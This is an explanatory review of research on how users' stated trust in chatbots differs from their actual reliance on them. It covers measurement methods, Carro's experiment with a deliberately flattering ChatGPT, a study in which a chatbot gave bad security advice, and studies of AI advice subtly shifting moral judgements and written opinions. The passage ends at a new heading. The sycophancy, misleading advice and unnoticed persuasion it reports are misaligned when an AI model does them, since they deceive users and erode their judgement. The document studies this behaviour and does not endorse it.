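# Self-reported trust and measured reliance on AI language models

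## Trust, reliance and how each is measured

Researchers and pollsters often ask people whether they trust AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The answers don't reliably predict how the same people will use a chatbot's advice. Some users call a chatbot unreliable but act on its advice anyway, while others rate it highly but keep to their own opinion. This matters for safety because someone who doubts a model in general may still act on a wrong answer.

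In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026), a doctoral student identified as P20 says of a language model, "I know that I cannot trust it", because it only produces words by probability. P20 still uses it for recipes, for scripts at work and, as a non-native speaker of English, to prepare for opening a bank account. When it kept suggesting ingredients that were not in the kitchen, P20 learned to word the request more exactly. P20 was not unusual among the 36 graduate students interviewed, of whom 35 used language models and 35 named made-up output as a risk. But 31 also said that they check answers against another source, and nobody observed whether P20 checked scripts before running them. Both the attitude and the conduct are self-reported in an interview, so it can suggest a contradiction between them but cannot establish one.

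### An attitude and a behaviour

The usual way of separating trust from reliance is older than chatbots. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed research on autopilots, ship navigation, process plants and other automation, and identified two opposite failures. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

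Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Reliance is the behaviour of using a system's output or acting on it, whatever the person thinks of the system.

Earlier writers had used "trust" for an expectation, for a willingness to take a risk, and for the risky act itself. To separate these meanings, Lee and See borrowed a scheme from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. They classed trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because if trust meant the act of relying, anything that made people rely on a machine, such as being overworked, would count as trust.

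People rely on machines for reasons besides trust. In Lee and See's account, a person's intention to rely on a system depends on trust, workload, the effort of engaging the system, perceived risk and self-confidence. Time constraints and errors in setting up the system may then determine whether the person acts on that intention. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. Conversely, a tired student might doubt a chatbot's code but use it anyway because he doubts his own more.

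How people use a system also affects how much they trust it. People who never use it have little chance of learning that it deserves trust, and people who trust it highly may monitor it less and so miss some of its faults.

According to Lee and See, trust "guides" reliance but does not completely determine it, so we should expect people's reported trust to differ somewhat from their actual reliance. Researchers need to explain how large the difference gets and whether it occurs when the advice is bad.

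Researchers have not always distinguished trust from reliance. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a position paper on explainable AI, compare two experiments that aimed to measure trust. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan measured it as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine's verdict on whether a hotel review was genuine. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues used a survey scale. Lai and Tan found that explanations raised trust and Cheng's group found that they did not, but the two teams had measured different things. Scharowski and colleagues warn that researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly assume that people will rely on a system, and that those who measure only behaviour may wrongly conclude that people trust it. Trust and reliance can also change differently within one study. In *PaperTrail* (2026), a tool for checking a model's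 claims against their sources lowered reported trust but did not significantly change reliance.

### Asking people

Self-reported trust is what a person says about trusting a system in a questionnaire, rating or interview. Psychologists favour scales of several items. A common scale by Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues has 12 statements about an automated system, and researchers add up or average the responses to get one number per person. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) used an eight-item scale written for AI, where 1 means strong agreement and 5 means strong disagreement. A lower number means more trust, except on the one negative item, "I am wary of the LLM" (large language model).

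A single trust score can combine answers to different kinds of statements. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 500 American adults rated 11 statements about using AI assistants for health information. Some concern the assistants' qualities, such as honesty or effectiveness. Others concern what the person would be willing to do, such as sharing details of a health problem, and three come close to a direct question about following advice, including "I would confidently act on the advice I was given by them."

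Zhou and colleagues averaged all 11 statements into a score for general trust. That average combines attitude and intention, which Lee and See treat as distinct. Participants agreed somewhat more with the statements about qualities (attitude) than with those about action (intention). Even the statements about acting on advice measured only what participants expected to do, since the participants had watched five prepared conversations and had no decision of their own to make.

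Single ratings are quicker but cover less. Zhou and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how comfortable they would feel using a language model, and then ordinary web search, for each of five health tasks, and calculated the difference. Large surveys mostly use such ratings. The answers depend on the topic. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents said they trusted language models at least somewhat on matters such as health, law and elections, compared with 38% on personal relationships.

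Interviews record the conditions that people attach to their trust. The interviewers in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) asked about topics including reliability, technical competence and "faith in the answers given". A computer science student quoted in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) had come to trust the chatbot more after checking its output and finding it "accurate or close enough", but still would not trust it fully for important tasks. On a five-point scale, he might have circled a 3 without giving these reasons. To learn such reasons, some experimenters add an open "why" question after a scale or have participants think aloud, according to *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a survey of over 100 papers by Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021).

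Researchers can also study records of real conversations instead of asking users questions. These records show what users typed next, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they largely don't show private beliefs or later decisions. For example, a user who thanks the chatbot and closes the window may have followed the advice or forgotten it.

### Setting people a task

To measure reliance, researchers usually give participants a task and record their answers. In a one-step design, participants see the question and the model's answer together and answer once. In a two-step design, they answer alone, see the model's response, and then keep or change their answer. Carro's participants, for example, had to name the month Napoleon died, consult a chatbot, and answer again. Two-step designs are much more common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026)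 reviewed 22 papers, of which 20 used two-step designs and four used one-step designs, including a few that used both.

Both designs have drawbacks. In a one-step experiment, researchers don't know what each participant would have answered unaided, so a match with the model may be a coincidence. A comparison group working without the model helps them estimate its effect. If 55 of 100 people working alone choose option B, and 75 of 100 choose it when the model recommends it, the recommendation accounts for about 20 of the 75. A two-step experiment shows whether each person changed their answer, but committing to a first answer makes people think harder about the question than they might at home, where many simply ask the chatbot. Lai and colleagues describe the first answer as a way to push people to deliberate instead of relying on the model. A two-step experiment may therefore understate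 everyday reliance.

Experimenters also decide whether to give ground-truth feedback, which means telling participants the correct answer after they decide. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got feedback adjusted to the quality of the advice, whereas without feedback, models changed the minds of unsure participants in 89% of final trials.

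The common measures are easiest to see in an invented case. Suppose a person answers ten multiple-choice questions in two steps, with these results:

| First answer | Model's answer | Final answer | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong (the same) | Wrong (the same) | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Right (switched) | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (kept) | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong (switched) | 2 |
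| Right | Wrong | Right (kept) | 1 |

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the model's, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Four of those eight matches required no influence from the model, because the person had already given the same answer. The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the model's answer, here 4 of 6, or 67%.

Unlike those two numbers, overreliance depends on who was right, because it means following the model when it is wrong. The model was wrong on four questions and the person finished with its answer on three of them, so overreliance was 75%. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The person did the former five times and the latter once, so appropriate reliance was 6 of 10, or 60%. The person had six right answers both before and after seeing the model's, so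 an agreement rate of 80% brought no gain in accuracy.

Not all researchers count this way when the person and the model make the same mistake. Raees and Papangelis describe an older convention that treats a shared mistake as overreliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise took a final answer that matched ChatGPT's wrong answer as a sign of overreliance, and found four such answers even among 30 cases in which participants had checked the sources.

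In 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed leaving out shared mistakes, because a person may reach the same wrong answer as the model without relying on it. They also proposed separate scores for cases where the person's first answer is wrong and the model's is right, and for cases where the first answer is right and the model's is wrong. In the invented example, the person corrected two of the three wrong answers in the first group and kept one of the three right answers in the second. Ten of the 22 papers used the older convention and ten used Schemmer's.

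Raees and Papangelis give yet another formula for overreliance, which divides the number of right answers changed to wrong ones on the model's advice by the total number of disagreements. This gives 2 of 6, or 33%, for the same behavior that came out at 75% above. Readers need to know the denominator each paper uses before they can compare overreliance percentages across papers.

For numerical estimates, where a person can go part of the way towards the advice, researchers use the weight of advice, which Scharowski and colleagues trace to the psychological literature on advice-taking:

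weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 40, sees the model's estimate of 80 and settles on 60 has moved 20 out of a possible 40, a weight of 0.5. Staying at 40 gives 0, and adopting 80 gives 1. Weights can also fall outside this range, since a final estimate of 90 gives 1.25 and one of 30 gives −0.25. When the first guess is close to the model's estimate, a trivial change can produce a large weight. A person who moves from 79 to 81 after seeing an estimate of 80 gets a weight of 2.

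Suppose the model's answer had also been 40. The weight of advice would then be undefined, whether the person stayed at 40 or moved to 50, because its denominator would be zero. The switch rate would not apply either, because there would be no different answer to switch to. The agreement rate could still be calculated, but it would be misleading, since a model that repeated every first answer would score 100% even with a person who ignored it. Yet hearing their own answer back may well affect people. They may become surer of it or skip a check they would otherwise have made. To detect this, an experimenter has to record something else, such as the person's confidence or, as Carro did, whether people keep consulting the model once it is optional.

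### Models that agree with the user

The difficulty matters in practice because language models tend to agree with, validate or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or balance, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Carro, like many others, attributes it to training on human ratings, since raters often prefer answers that agree with them.

She separates agreement on facts from agreement on opinions. If a user believes that Napoleon died in June and the model agrees, an experimenter can check the date in a reference book (he died in May) and score overreliance. If a user describes a political conviction or a quarrel with a friend and the model agrees, there is usually no correct answer to check against. The experimenter can still measure whether the user became more convinced or less willing to apologise, but can't score overreliance or appropriate reliance in the strict sense.

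*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) treats a complimentary tone and a tendency to shift towards the user's position as separate features, and a model can have either without the other. A model that drops its objection in a neutral tone is still sycophantic, and its sycophancy is presumably harder to notice.

### Three explanations of the gap

Researchers have offered three main accounts of why reports and behaviour differ, and P20 would fit any of them. On the most worrying account, P20 sincerely believes that the model cannot be trusted, but that belief has little effect on behaviour when a fluent answer is on the screen. Another account is that much of the gap comes from how trust and reliance are measured. P20 was speaking of the model in general, while the recipe was one request on one evening, and even a perfectly consistent person's general rating need not match a count of particular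 answers. The third account is that P20 may be acting sensibly. A bad recipe does little harm, a faulty script will often fail when it runs, and someone about to open a bank account in a second language may have no better adviser.

These accounts can all be partly true, but they predict different results. If people's behaviour doesn't follow their attitudes, those who voice distrust should follow false advice about as often as those who don't. If the gap between stated trust and measured reliance comes from how the two are measured, it should shrink when the question and the task concern the same answer from the same model. If following a distrusted source is reasonable, people should do it least when a mistake would have serious consequences or when they have better information.

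## The 2024 experiment in which users followed a sycophantic model they called unreliable

In Carro's experiment, published in December 2024, sixteen people consulted a flattering chatbot on three questions in a row and submitted its answer each time. Fifteen of them then described it as neither reliable nor accurate. The result suggests that distrust fails to change behaviour, but Carro's weak criterion for following the model limits how much it proves.

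### The task

Carro recruited people in the United Kingdom, the United States, Australia and Canada through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each received £1.50 for completing the form. She kept the results of 100 participants, 50 in each of two groups. Most already had a good deal of experience with language models.

The control group used standard ChatGPT. The treatment group used a custom version that Carro made with OpenAI's GPT Editor, a tool for giving ChatGPT standing instructions. She instructed the model to affirm whatever the user believed, never correct a mistake, and offer enthusiastic praise.

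Participants answered three factual questions about topics such as quantities, countries, animals and dates. The questions were hard enough that help was useful, but each had a limited set of possible answers, so participants could guess. Everyone had to consult the model on the first question. On the second and third, they could use it again if they found it trustworthy and useful, or rely on their own knowledge. Carro did not allow web searches, books or help from other people.

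After each question, she showed half of each group the correct answer. People who discover that a model has misled them may distrust it just for being wrong. If those who never saw the answers also lost trust, the more likely cause would be that the model agreed with them.

To measure reliance, Carro checked whether participants had entered each question into the model as instructed and whether their final answer followed the model's. She counted anyone who failed either check as having skipped the model. To measure self-reported trust, she gave participants the eight-item scale before and after the task. At the end she also asked open questions, including one about how helpful and reliable ChatGPT had been in providing accurate information.

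### What participants did and said

In the control group, 47 of 50 people used and followed the model on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 in the treatment group. Carro writes that the groups trusted the model 94% and 58% "of the time", but these figures are the percentages of people who did so on all three questions. Some of the other 21 people in the treatment group may have followed it once or twice. She reports no significance test for this comparison, though a gap of 36 percentage points between groups of 50 would very rarely arise by chance.

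Of the 29, 16 had not seen the correct answers and 13 had. If the treatment group split evenly, 16 of 25 people without the answers kept following the model, compared with 13 of 25 with them. A difference of three people is too small to show whether seeing the answers made users less likely to follow the model. A chatbot that repeats the user's guess is right whenever the guess is right, so for people who guessed well, the answers may have confirmed what the model said. Carro does not report how many first answers were correct.

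Sixteen participants followed the model throughout without seeing the answers. Of these, 15 (93.75%) said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 (75%) attributed this to its tendency to agree with them. Only two people in the half of the treatment group that did not see the answers said anything positive about the model. One called it reliable, and the other wrote that "it was nice to make me believe in my answer".

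The trust scale gives a less dramatic picture. Across the treatment group, average responses to all eight items moved towards less trust, but none by more than one point on the five-point scale. In the control group they moved towards more trust. Carro then compared scores before and after the task in each of the four subgroups:

| Model | Saw correct answers | Self-reported trust | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
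| Sycophantic | Yes | Fell | 0.0016 |
| Sycophantic | No | No significant change | 0.2609 |
| Standard ChatGPT | Yes | Rose | 0.0114 |
| Standard ChatGPT | No | Rose | 0.0304 |

A p value of 0.2609 means that a change at least that large would appear about one time in four even if trust had stayed the same. Nearly everyone in this subgroup criticised the model in their own words, yet the questionnaire showed no clear loss of trust. The two forms of self-report were therefore inconsistent with each other, regardless of how either compares with behaviour.

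Carro concludes that sycophancy lowered trust whether or not people could check the answers. For those who couldn't, the evidence comes from written comments, not from the scale, where the change was not significant. That result doesn't rule out a modest fall in trust, which a test on about 25 people can easily miss. Nor does it establish that the two subgroups differed, even though the change was significant among people who could check.

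One likely reason for the disagreement is that participants were rating different things. Nobody had used the custom model before the task, so their first ratings must have been about language models they already knew. Afterwards, they could think the custom model was hopeless without changing their opinion of language models in general. Many participants made this distinction. In the treatment group, 38% said they would keep using language models under other conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT, and they mostly blamed the custom version or the prompt Carro had told them to enter. Another 20% were willing to continue because their past experience had been so good.

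The wording of the scale may also have mattered. The scale, from Robert Hoffman and colleagues' *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), covers a tool's predictability and speed as well as whether its answers are right. A chatbot that always agrees is highly predictable. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the treatment group as a whole also rated the model lower on predictability and speed.

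A poorly designed questionnaire is a less likely explanation. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, tested the same scale on 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems in operation, and found it performed well. They also found signs that trust and distrust are separate attitudes that a person can hold at the same time. Carro's participants may therefore have developed distrust that the scale, with only one negative item, was poorly suited to detect.

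### Why following and ignoring looked the same

The larger problem is in the measure of behaviour, because the sycophantic model gave participants their own first answer back.

Suppose two participants are asked in which month Napoleon died, both suggest June, and the model praises the answer. The first is reassured and submits June. The second recognizes the praise as flattery and ignores it, but submits June because it is still his best guess. Carro's scoring counts both as trusting the model. To be counted as distrusting it after asking, the second would have had to submit a month that neither he nor the model had proposed.

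Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that nobody can infer reliance from the final decision in such a case. Every case in Carro's treatment group was supposed to be of this kind.

Much of the apparent contradiction then disappears. A participant who thought "it only agrees with me, so I'll go by my own judgement" would have kept their first answer, called the model unreliable, and been counted as following a model they distrusted, even though their behaviour matched their attitude.

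The decision to consult the model at all is better evidence. Typing a question into a chatbot takes time, and people on Prolific earn more by finishing quickly, yet these 16 went back to the model twice when they didn't have to. Some may have wanted reassurance, and others may have thought the researcher expected it. Lee and See's definition of trust requires that a person could come to harm, but these participants risked little, since they were paid for completing the form and a wrong answer apparently had no consequences for them.

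It's also unclear when the 16 decided the model was unreliable, because Carro collected their verdicts only after the third question. Some may have taken the model's first agreement as confirmation and recognised the flattery only near the end, once it had kept agreeing, or when they reflected on it for the survey. They would then have judged the model unreliable after following it, which is much less surprising than following it while believing it unreliable.

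### Who was left out, and how blatant the flattery was

Carro rejected 70 of the 170 participants (41%). She says that either the participant had not followed instructions or the custom model had malfunctioned by putting accuracy ahead of agreement. She doesn't report in the paper how many people she rejected for each reason, which groups they came from, or how she assigned participants to groups.

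A malfunction of that sort could happen only in the treatment group, and only to someone whose first answer was wrong, because the model can agree with a correct answer and still be accurate. Excluding those cases probably left a treatment group with better first answers than usual, which would also have made the model right more often. The other reason for exclusion may have removed some people who disliked the model too much to use it as instructed. Both exclusions could have made the remaining treatment group look more willing to follow the model, but nobody can say by how much without a breakdown of the exclusions.

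Carro names the exaggerated agreement as the study's main limitation. Her model both praised and echoed users, so she could not tell whether its tone or its substance put them off. Sun later varied the two separately and found that shifting towards the user's view lowered trust in a complimentary model but raised it in a neutral one. The effusive praise may have helped the 12 people in Carro's experiment who noticed the agreement. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, a subtler test by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), 24 novices debugged machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one that backed up their misconceptions and one that corrected them, and 71% noticed no difference.

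The session was also short, with participants spending less than 30 minutes on the task and making only two free choices about whether to use the model. Carro notes that trust may take longer than that to form. Users may also need more time to tire of a chatbot that never adds anything.

### What survives

The comparison between the two groups is stronger evidence than the finding about the 16. Carro's scoring favored the sycophantic model, because anyone who consulted it and kept their own answer counted as a follower. Even so, 18 fewer people followed it throughout than followed standard ChatGPT. Self-reported trust fell in the treatment group and rose in the control group. In this experiment, blatant sycophancy therefore lowered both trust and reliance overall.

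People may have stopped using the sycophantic model because it wasn't useful rather than because they disapproved of it. A chatbot that repeats a user's guess about Napoleon gives them no new information, whereas standard ChatGPT could tell them something they didn't know. The models Carro gave her two groups differed in both usefulness and flattery, and her design can't separate the effects.

The result is also early, and it comes from a 2024 chatbot customized to have an exaggerated personality. Later experiments have not all found the same thing. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people trusted a sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that users trusted GPT-5.4-mini less when it was instructed to put accuracy before agreement than in its default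 version, which was often sycophantic. Carro's control group used ordinary ChatGPT, and she did not show that it was free of sycophancy, so she compared extreme agreement with whatever level ChatGPT had at the time.

### Separating following from keeping one's answer

Researchers can tell whether a person followed a model's advice only when it differs from the person's first answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and could earn a bonus for accuracy both before and after seeing it. The researchers measured reliance in cases where the advice conflicted with the first answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the advice on the last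 question always differed from the participant's answer, and the researchers compared how often participants switched with the rate they would expect by chance from people who were equally unsure.

A sycophantic model is harder to test because it stops being sycophantic once it disagrees with the user. Participants would first have to see it flatter them. One group could answer several questions with a flattering model and another with an ordinary one, and then each participant could rate their model's reliability. On a final question, both models would give the same wrong answer, chosen to contradict the participant. If people who had just called the flattering model unreliable switched to its answer as often as people who trusted the ordinary one, their distrust would not have protected them from the error. If they rarely switched, they were probably sticking to their own guesses earlier,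 when they seemed to be following the model.

Even in this test, a sycophantic model that suddenly objects may be unusually persuasive, since the user may assume it has a very good reason. If the model occasionally disagreed in earlier rounds, the final objection would be less surprising, but the model would also be less sycophantic.

The experimenter would also have to record confidence before and after the model's reply to detect any effect on people who never change an answer. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that even a perfectly logical person becomes surer of a hypothesis, without getting nearer the truth, if they mistake examples generated from that hypothesis for independent evidence. Carro's participants might have kept the same month for the question about Napoleon but become much more certain of it. A further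 group that answered every question twice without a model would show how often people keep their first answer, and how much surer of it they become, when nothing has agreed with them.

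## The view that stated distrust gives little protection

Carro's scoring could not distinguish people who followed a chatbot they distrusted from people who kept their own answer. A better test is to give people bad advice that conflicts with what they would otherwise do. In such tests, some participants have doubted the advice and taken it anyway.

A few such cases don't establish the pessimistic view that distrust has little effect on what people do. Distrust might still make people follow bad advice less often, so those who report it have to be compared with those who don't.

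### The "trust reliance paradox"

The phrase "trust reliance paradox" comes from *Towards a Trust Reliance Paradox?* (Schmitt, Wambsganss and colleagues, 2021), which reports an experiment with 156 people from before ChatGPT's release. Participants trusted an algorithm's advice less when it was incorrect, but still changed their answers towards it. Schmitt and colleagues call this a paradoxical gap between stated trust and actual behaviour.

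Someone who half trusts a colleague's estimate may sensibly move part of the way towards it. The result is therefore a paradox only if people moved about as far towards advice they distrusted as towards advice they trusted, so the question mark in the paper's title is justified. Another finding suggests that stated trust and reliance are connected. Information about the system's accuracy raised both when the advice was wrong and lowered both when it was right. This made the information harmful, but trust and reliance still moved in the same direction.

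### Bad advice about computer security

A smaller experiment came closer to everyday chatbot use. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people, none of them security professionals, to set up a laptop for working from home. Participants changed settings in a real copy of Windows, running in a virtual machine, and consulted a chatbot about passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, disk encryption and automatic screen locks. They believed they were testing the chatbot's usefulness. The order of the five topics varied between participants, and the chatbot gave bad advice on each person's last two, such as choosing a very short password or turning off the screen lock. Participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness from 1 to 5 after each topic.

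Participants completed 16 of the 30 bad-advice tasks as the chatbot recommended. Four people rated the chatbot very low and followed its advice anyway, while five rated it low and did not. One of the four, P11, wrote "I dislike AI and I don't trust it" but opened two firewall ports on its advice. Another participant, P5, said of the password advice "I didn't know if I could trust it", then made a password from the names of an acquaintance and that person's pet.

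If each of those nine people counts as one task, doubters followed the bad advice in 4 of 9 tasks (44%), and everyone else in 12 of 21 (57%). With so few tasks, distrust could have made no difference or a very large one. The counts are also uncertain, because Lit and colleagues say elsewhere that eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it, which would make at least 20 tasks, not 16. For encryption, the bad advice was to leave the drive as it was, so a participant who got confused and gave up, as P12 did, had the same result as one who followed the advice.

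The instructions may have pushed people to comply. They told participants to consult the chatbot and described the finished job as one done "based on the advice of" it. Participants also had no internet access to look for anything else. P15 wrote, "I trust it because I was told to use it". Lit and colleagues accept that some participants may have felt they had to finish, but reply that an employee with a company chatbot would feel the same. That is a fair defence of the scenario's realism, but it also means that some of the compliance may reflect obedience to an employer rather than indifference to one's own doubts.

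Five of the six people who got bad advice about screen locks distrusted it, compared with two of six for antivirus software. Pressure can't explain this difference, since the instructions were much the same throughout. Participants mostly resisted when they knew something about the subject, although passwords were an exception.

P2, a cashier who had not used a chatbot in the previous month, got bad advice on both antivirus software and firewalls and distrusted it both times. The recommendation to run several antivirus programs conflicted with what she had heard before, and she thought poorly of the products the chatbot listed, so she largely ignored it. About firewalls she knew nothing. She followed those instructions with, in her words, "little confidence in their correctness". What protected her was some knowledge of antivirus software, since she was equally distrustful in both cases.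 (Technical faults wiped the log of her session, so the evidence is her own account.)

### General doubt and particular answers

One explanation is that people doubt chatbots in general but decide whether to rely on each answer separately. A person can know that chatbots sometimes make things up without knowing whether a particular answer is made up, and a general warning label doesn't help them find out.

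In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce. Some respondents said they always verified ChatGPT's output but also admitted accepting its summaries uncritically. Perhaps people don't think of summaries as needing verification. Another respondent wrote that hallucinations "made me a bit suspicious, but I still don't use ChatGPT any less". As with P20, these are self-reports, with no record of what the respondents did.

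P7, a participant in the security experiment, found the last two tasks easier to judge because they involved deciding whether to encrypt the drive and how soon to lock the screen. The earlier tasks seemed to have only one way of doing them. By the screen lock task, P7 had stopped "blindly following" the chatbot, though its advice had also become worse by then.

Doubt can also fade with repetition. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written short opinion pieces with an assistant that suggested how to continue. Two said they read the first few suggestions in full, then accepted later ones without reading to the end. If a model's early answers are good, people may have stopped checking by the time it makes a mistake.

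### Doubting oneself more than the model

P2 followed the firewall advice because she had no better alternative. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found a similar pattern in two studies with 1,925 participants. People who scored high on "personal fear of invalidity", a tendency to worry about being wrong, were more likely to be swayed by ChatGPT. Trust in AI was unrelated to how much ChatGPT's advice swayed participants.

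This is some of the best evidence for the pessimistic view, because it comes from a large sample and concerns trust directly. A manager could have better predicted which employees would follow a bad recommendation by asking how much they feared mistakes than by asking whether they trusted AI. But the anxious participants were also more easily swayed by experts, so the trait seems to affect how people take advice from anyone. Ikeda's result also concerns trust in AI as a whole, so it leaves open whether distrust of a particular recommendation would have protected people from it.

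### Persuasive reasons and polished prose

The bad security advice often came with a reason. The chatbot justified short passwords by calling long ones outdated, and recommended a second antivirus program to catch whatever the first one missed. One participant thought this was "a smart move". Lit and colleagues believe such reasoning helped deceive people who lacked the knowledge to recognize that it was wrong.

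Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether reasons make the difference. They used a well-known moral dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Participants read advice for or against pushing him and then gave their own judgement. The advice either included an argument or consisted of the bare recommendation, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". These are the percentages of the 1,269 participants, by group, who thought it right to push:

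| Adviser | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

Including an argument made no significant difference to the advice's influence, although participants rated advice with an argument as more plausible. They also gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the human-sounding adviser (2.28 against 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 6) but followed it about as much. In both cases, participants' ratings poorly predicted how much the advice influenced them.

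Authority may still have a modest effect. When the advice included an argument, the two recommendations produced judgements 43 points apart if the advice was attributed to ChatGPT and 57 points apart if it was attributed to a moral advisor. Participants gave their ratings after making their judgements, and Krügel and colleagues suspect that they were partly justifying what they had already done. Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT found the same advice more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral advisor, as if to make up for the chatbot's lack of authority.

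The experiment also did not remove polished prose, since even the bare recommendation was well written. Bhat and colleagues interviewed writers, some of whom took good writing as a sign of knowledge. One said the vocabulary sounded like that of someone who had researched the topic, and "that's why I kinda started believing in it". Fluent wording might influence readers even if they pay little attention to the argument.

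### The effort of finding an alternative

Krügel and colleagues think their participants welcomed advice from anyone because moral dilemmas are unpleasant to think about and advice gave them an easy way to stop. If so, a person can accept advice without trusting the adviser at all.

Writing assistants create a similar temptation, because accepting a suggested sentence with one keystroke is easier than thinking of a better one. One writer told Bhat and colleagues, "For me, suggestions are more like a default," and others kept any suggestion that didn't contradict what they meant to say.

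If people accept suggestions to save effort, though, they save little time. In a larger set of 1,291 writing sessions, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner than people without one, apparently because reading and judging suggestions also takes time. They may still have found judging a sentence less tiring than composing one. Saving effort is a plausible explanation, but these experiments did not test it, because none varied how hard it was to find an alternative.

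### Influence that people do not notice

Distrust can't protect people from influence they don't notice. To detect such influence, researchers have to measure the effect of advice and ask people whether it affected them. In December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl did both for *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023). Participants judged either the bridge dilemma or a milder version in which someone can switch the trolley to a track where it kills one person. Afterwards, 80% said they would have made the same judgement without ChatGPT's advice, but only 67% said this of other participants.

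The 80% figure is weak evidence that participants underestimated ChatGPT's influence on them. In the bridge dilemma, 63% of participants thought pushing was right when ChatGPT advised it, compared with 25% when ChatGPT advised against it. If the two groups started out alike, the advice changed the judgement of at least 19% of people, averaged across the groups. Across the whole experiment, 20% said they would have judged differently without the advice, which is close to that minimum.

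But the people who said the advice had swayed them seem not to have been the ones it swayed. Krügel and colleagues used the answers to work out what each group would have thought without advice. If the right people had admitted being swayed, these estimates should have been the same for the groups advised for and against the sacrifice. They still differed in every comparison, and in three of the four the difference was not significantly smaller than in the judgments people actually gave. People were evidently poor at telling whether the advice had changed their minds.

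The experiment probably overstates the influence of the advice. The researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both the adviser and the advice, and people who forgot the advice are unlikely to have been much affected by it. The trolley problem was also hypothetical, so participants' judgements had no real consequences for them.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI writing assistant that argued for one side. According to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people without one to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and were more likely to say afterwards that they held its opinion.

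Bhat and colleagues interviewed writers who had used a similar assistant, and the interviews suggest why such influence is easy to miss. The writers felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion. One said the assistant had not influenced the text, "Because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions." But the writers could not choose which ideas the assistant offered. Another writer had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted text about fake news and harassment because the suggestions "weren't wrong".

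In the 1,291 sessions, the topics the assistant suggested strongly predicted the topics of the finished essays, even after the researchers allowed for text writers had accepted directly. Some overlap was inevitable, since the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed. The sessions and the interviews also involved different people, so nobody can match a writer's denial with a measurement of that writer's essay.

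Distrust did help some writers who noticed the slant. One saw that the suggestions were too favourable to social media, deleted them and wrote a more negative piece. The assistant did not change this writer's position, but it still supplied some of the points to argue against.

Other people notice a distortion and dislike it, but accept it anyway. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote political opinion paragraphs with and without AI. Readers who didn't know which was which thought the writers more opinionated, competent and privileged when they had used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about them. When Röttger and colleagues used the writers' responses to train models that reduced the distortions, writers became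 less willing to accept the text. The writers may have cared more about sounding competent than about being misrepresented.

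## Whether the gap comes from the measurements

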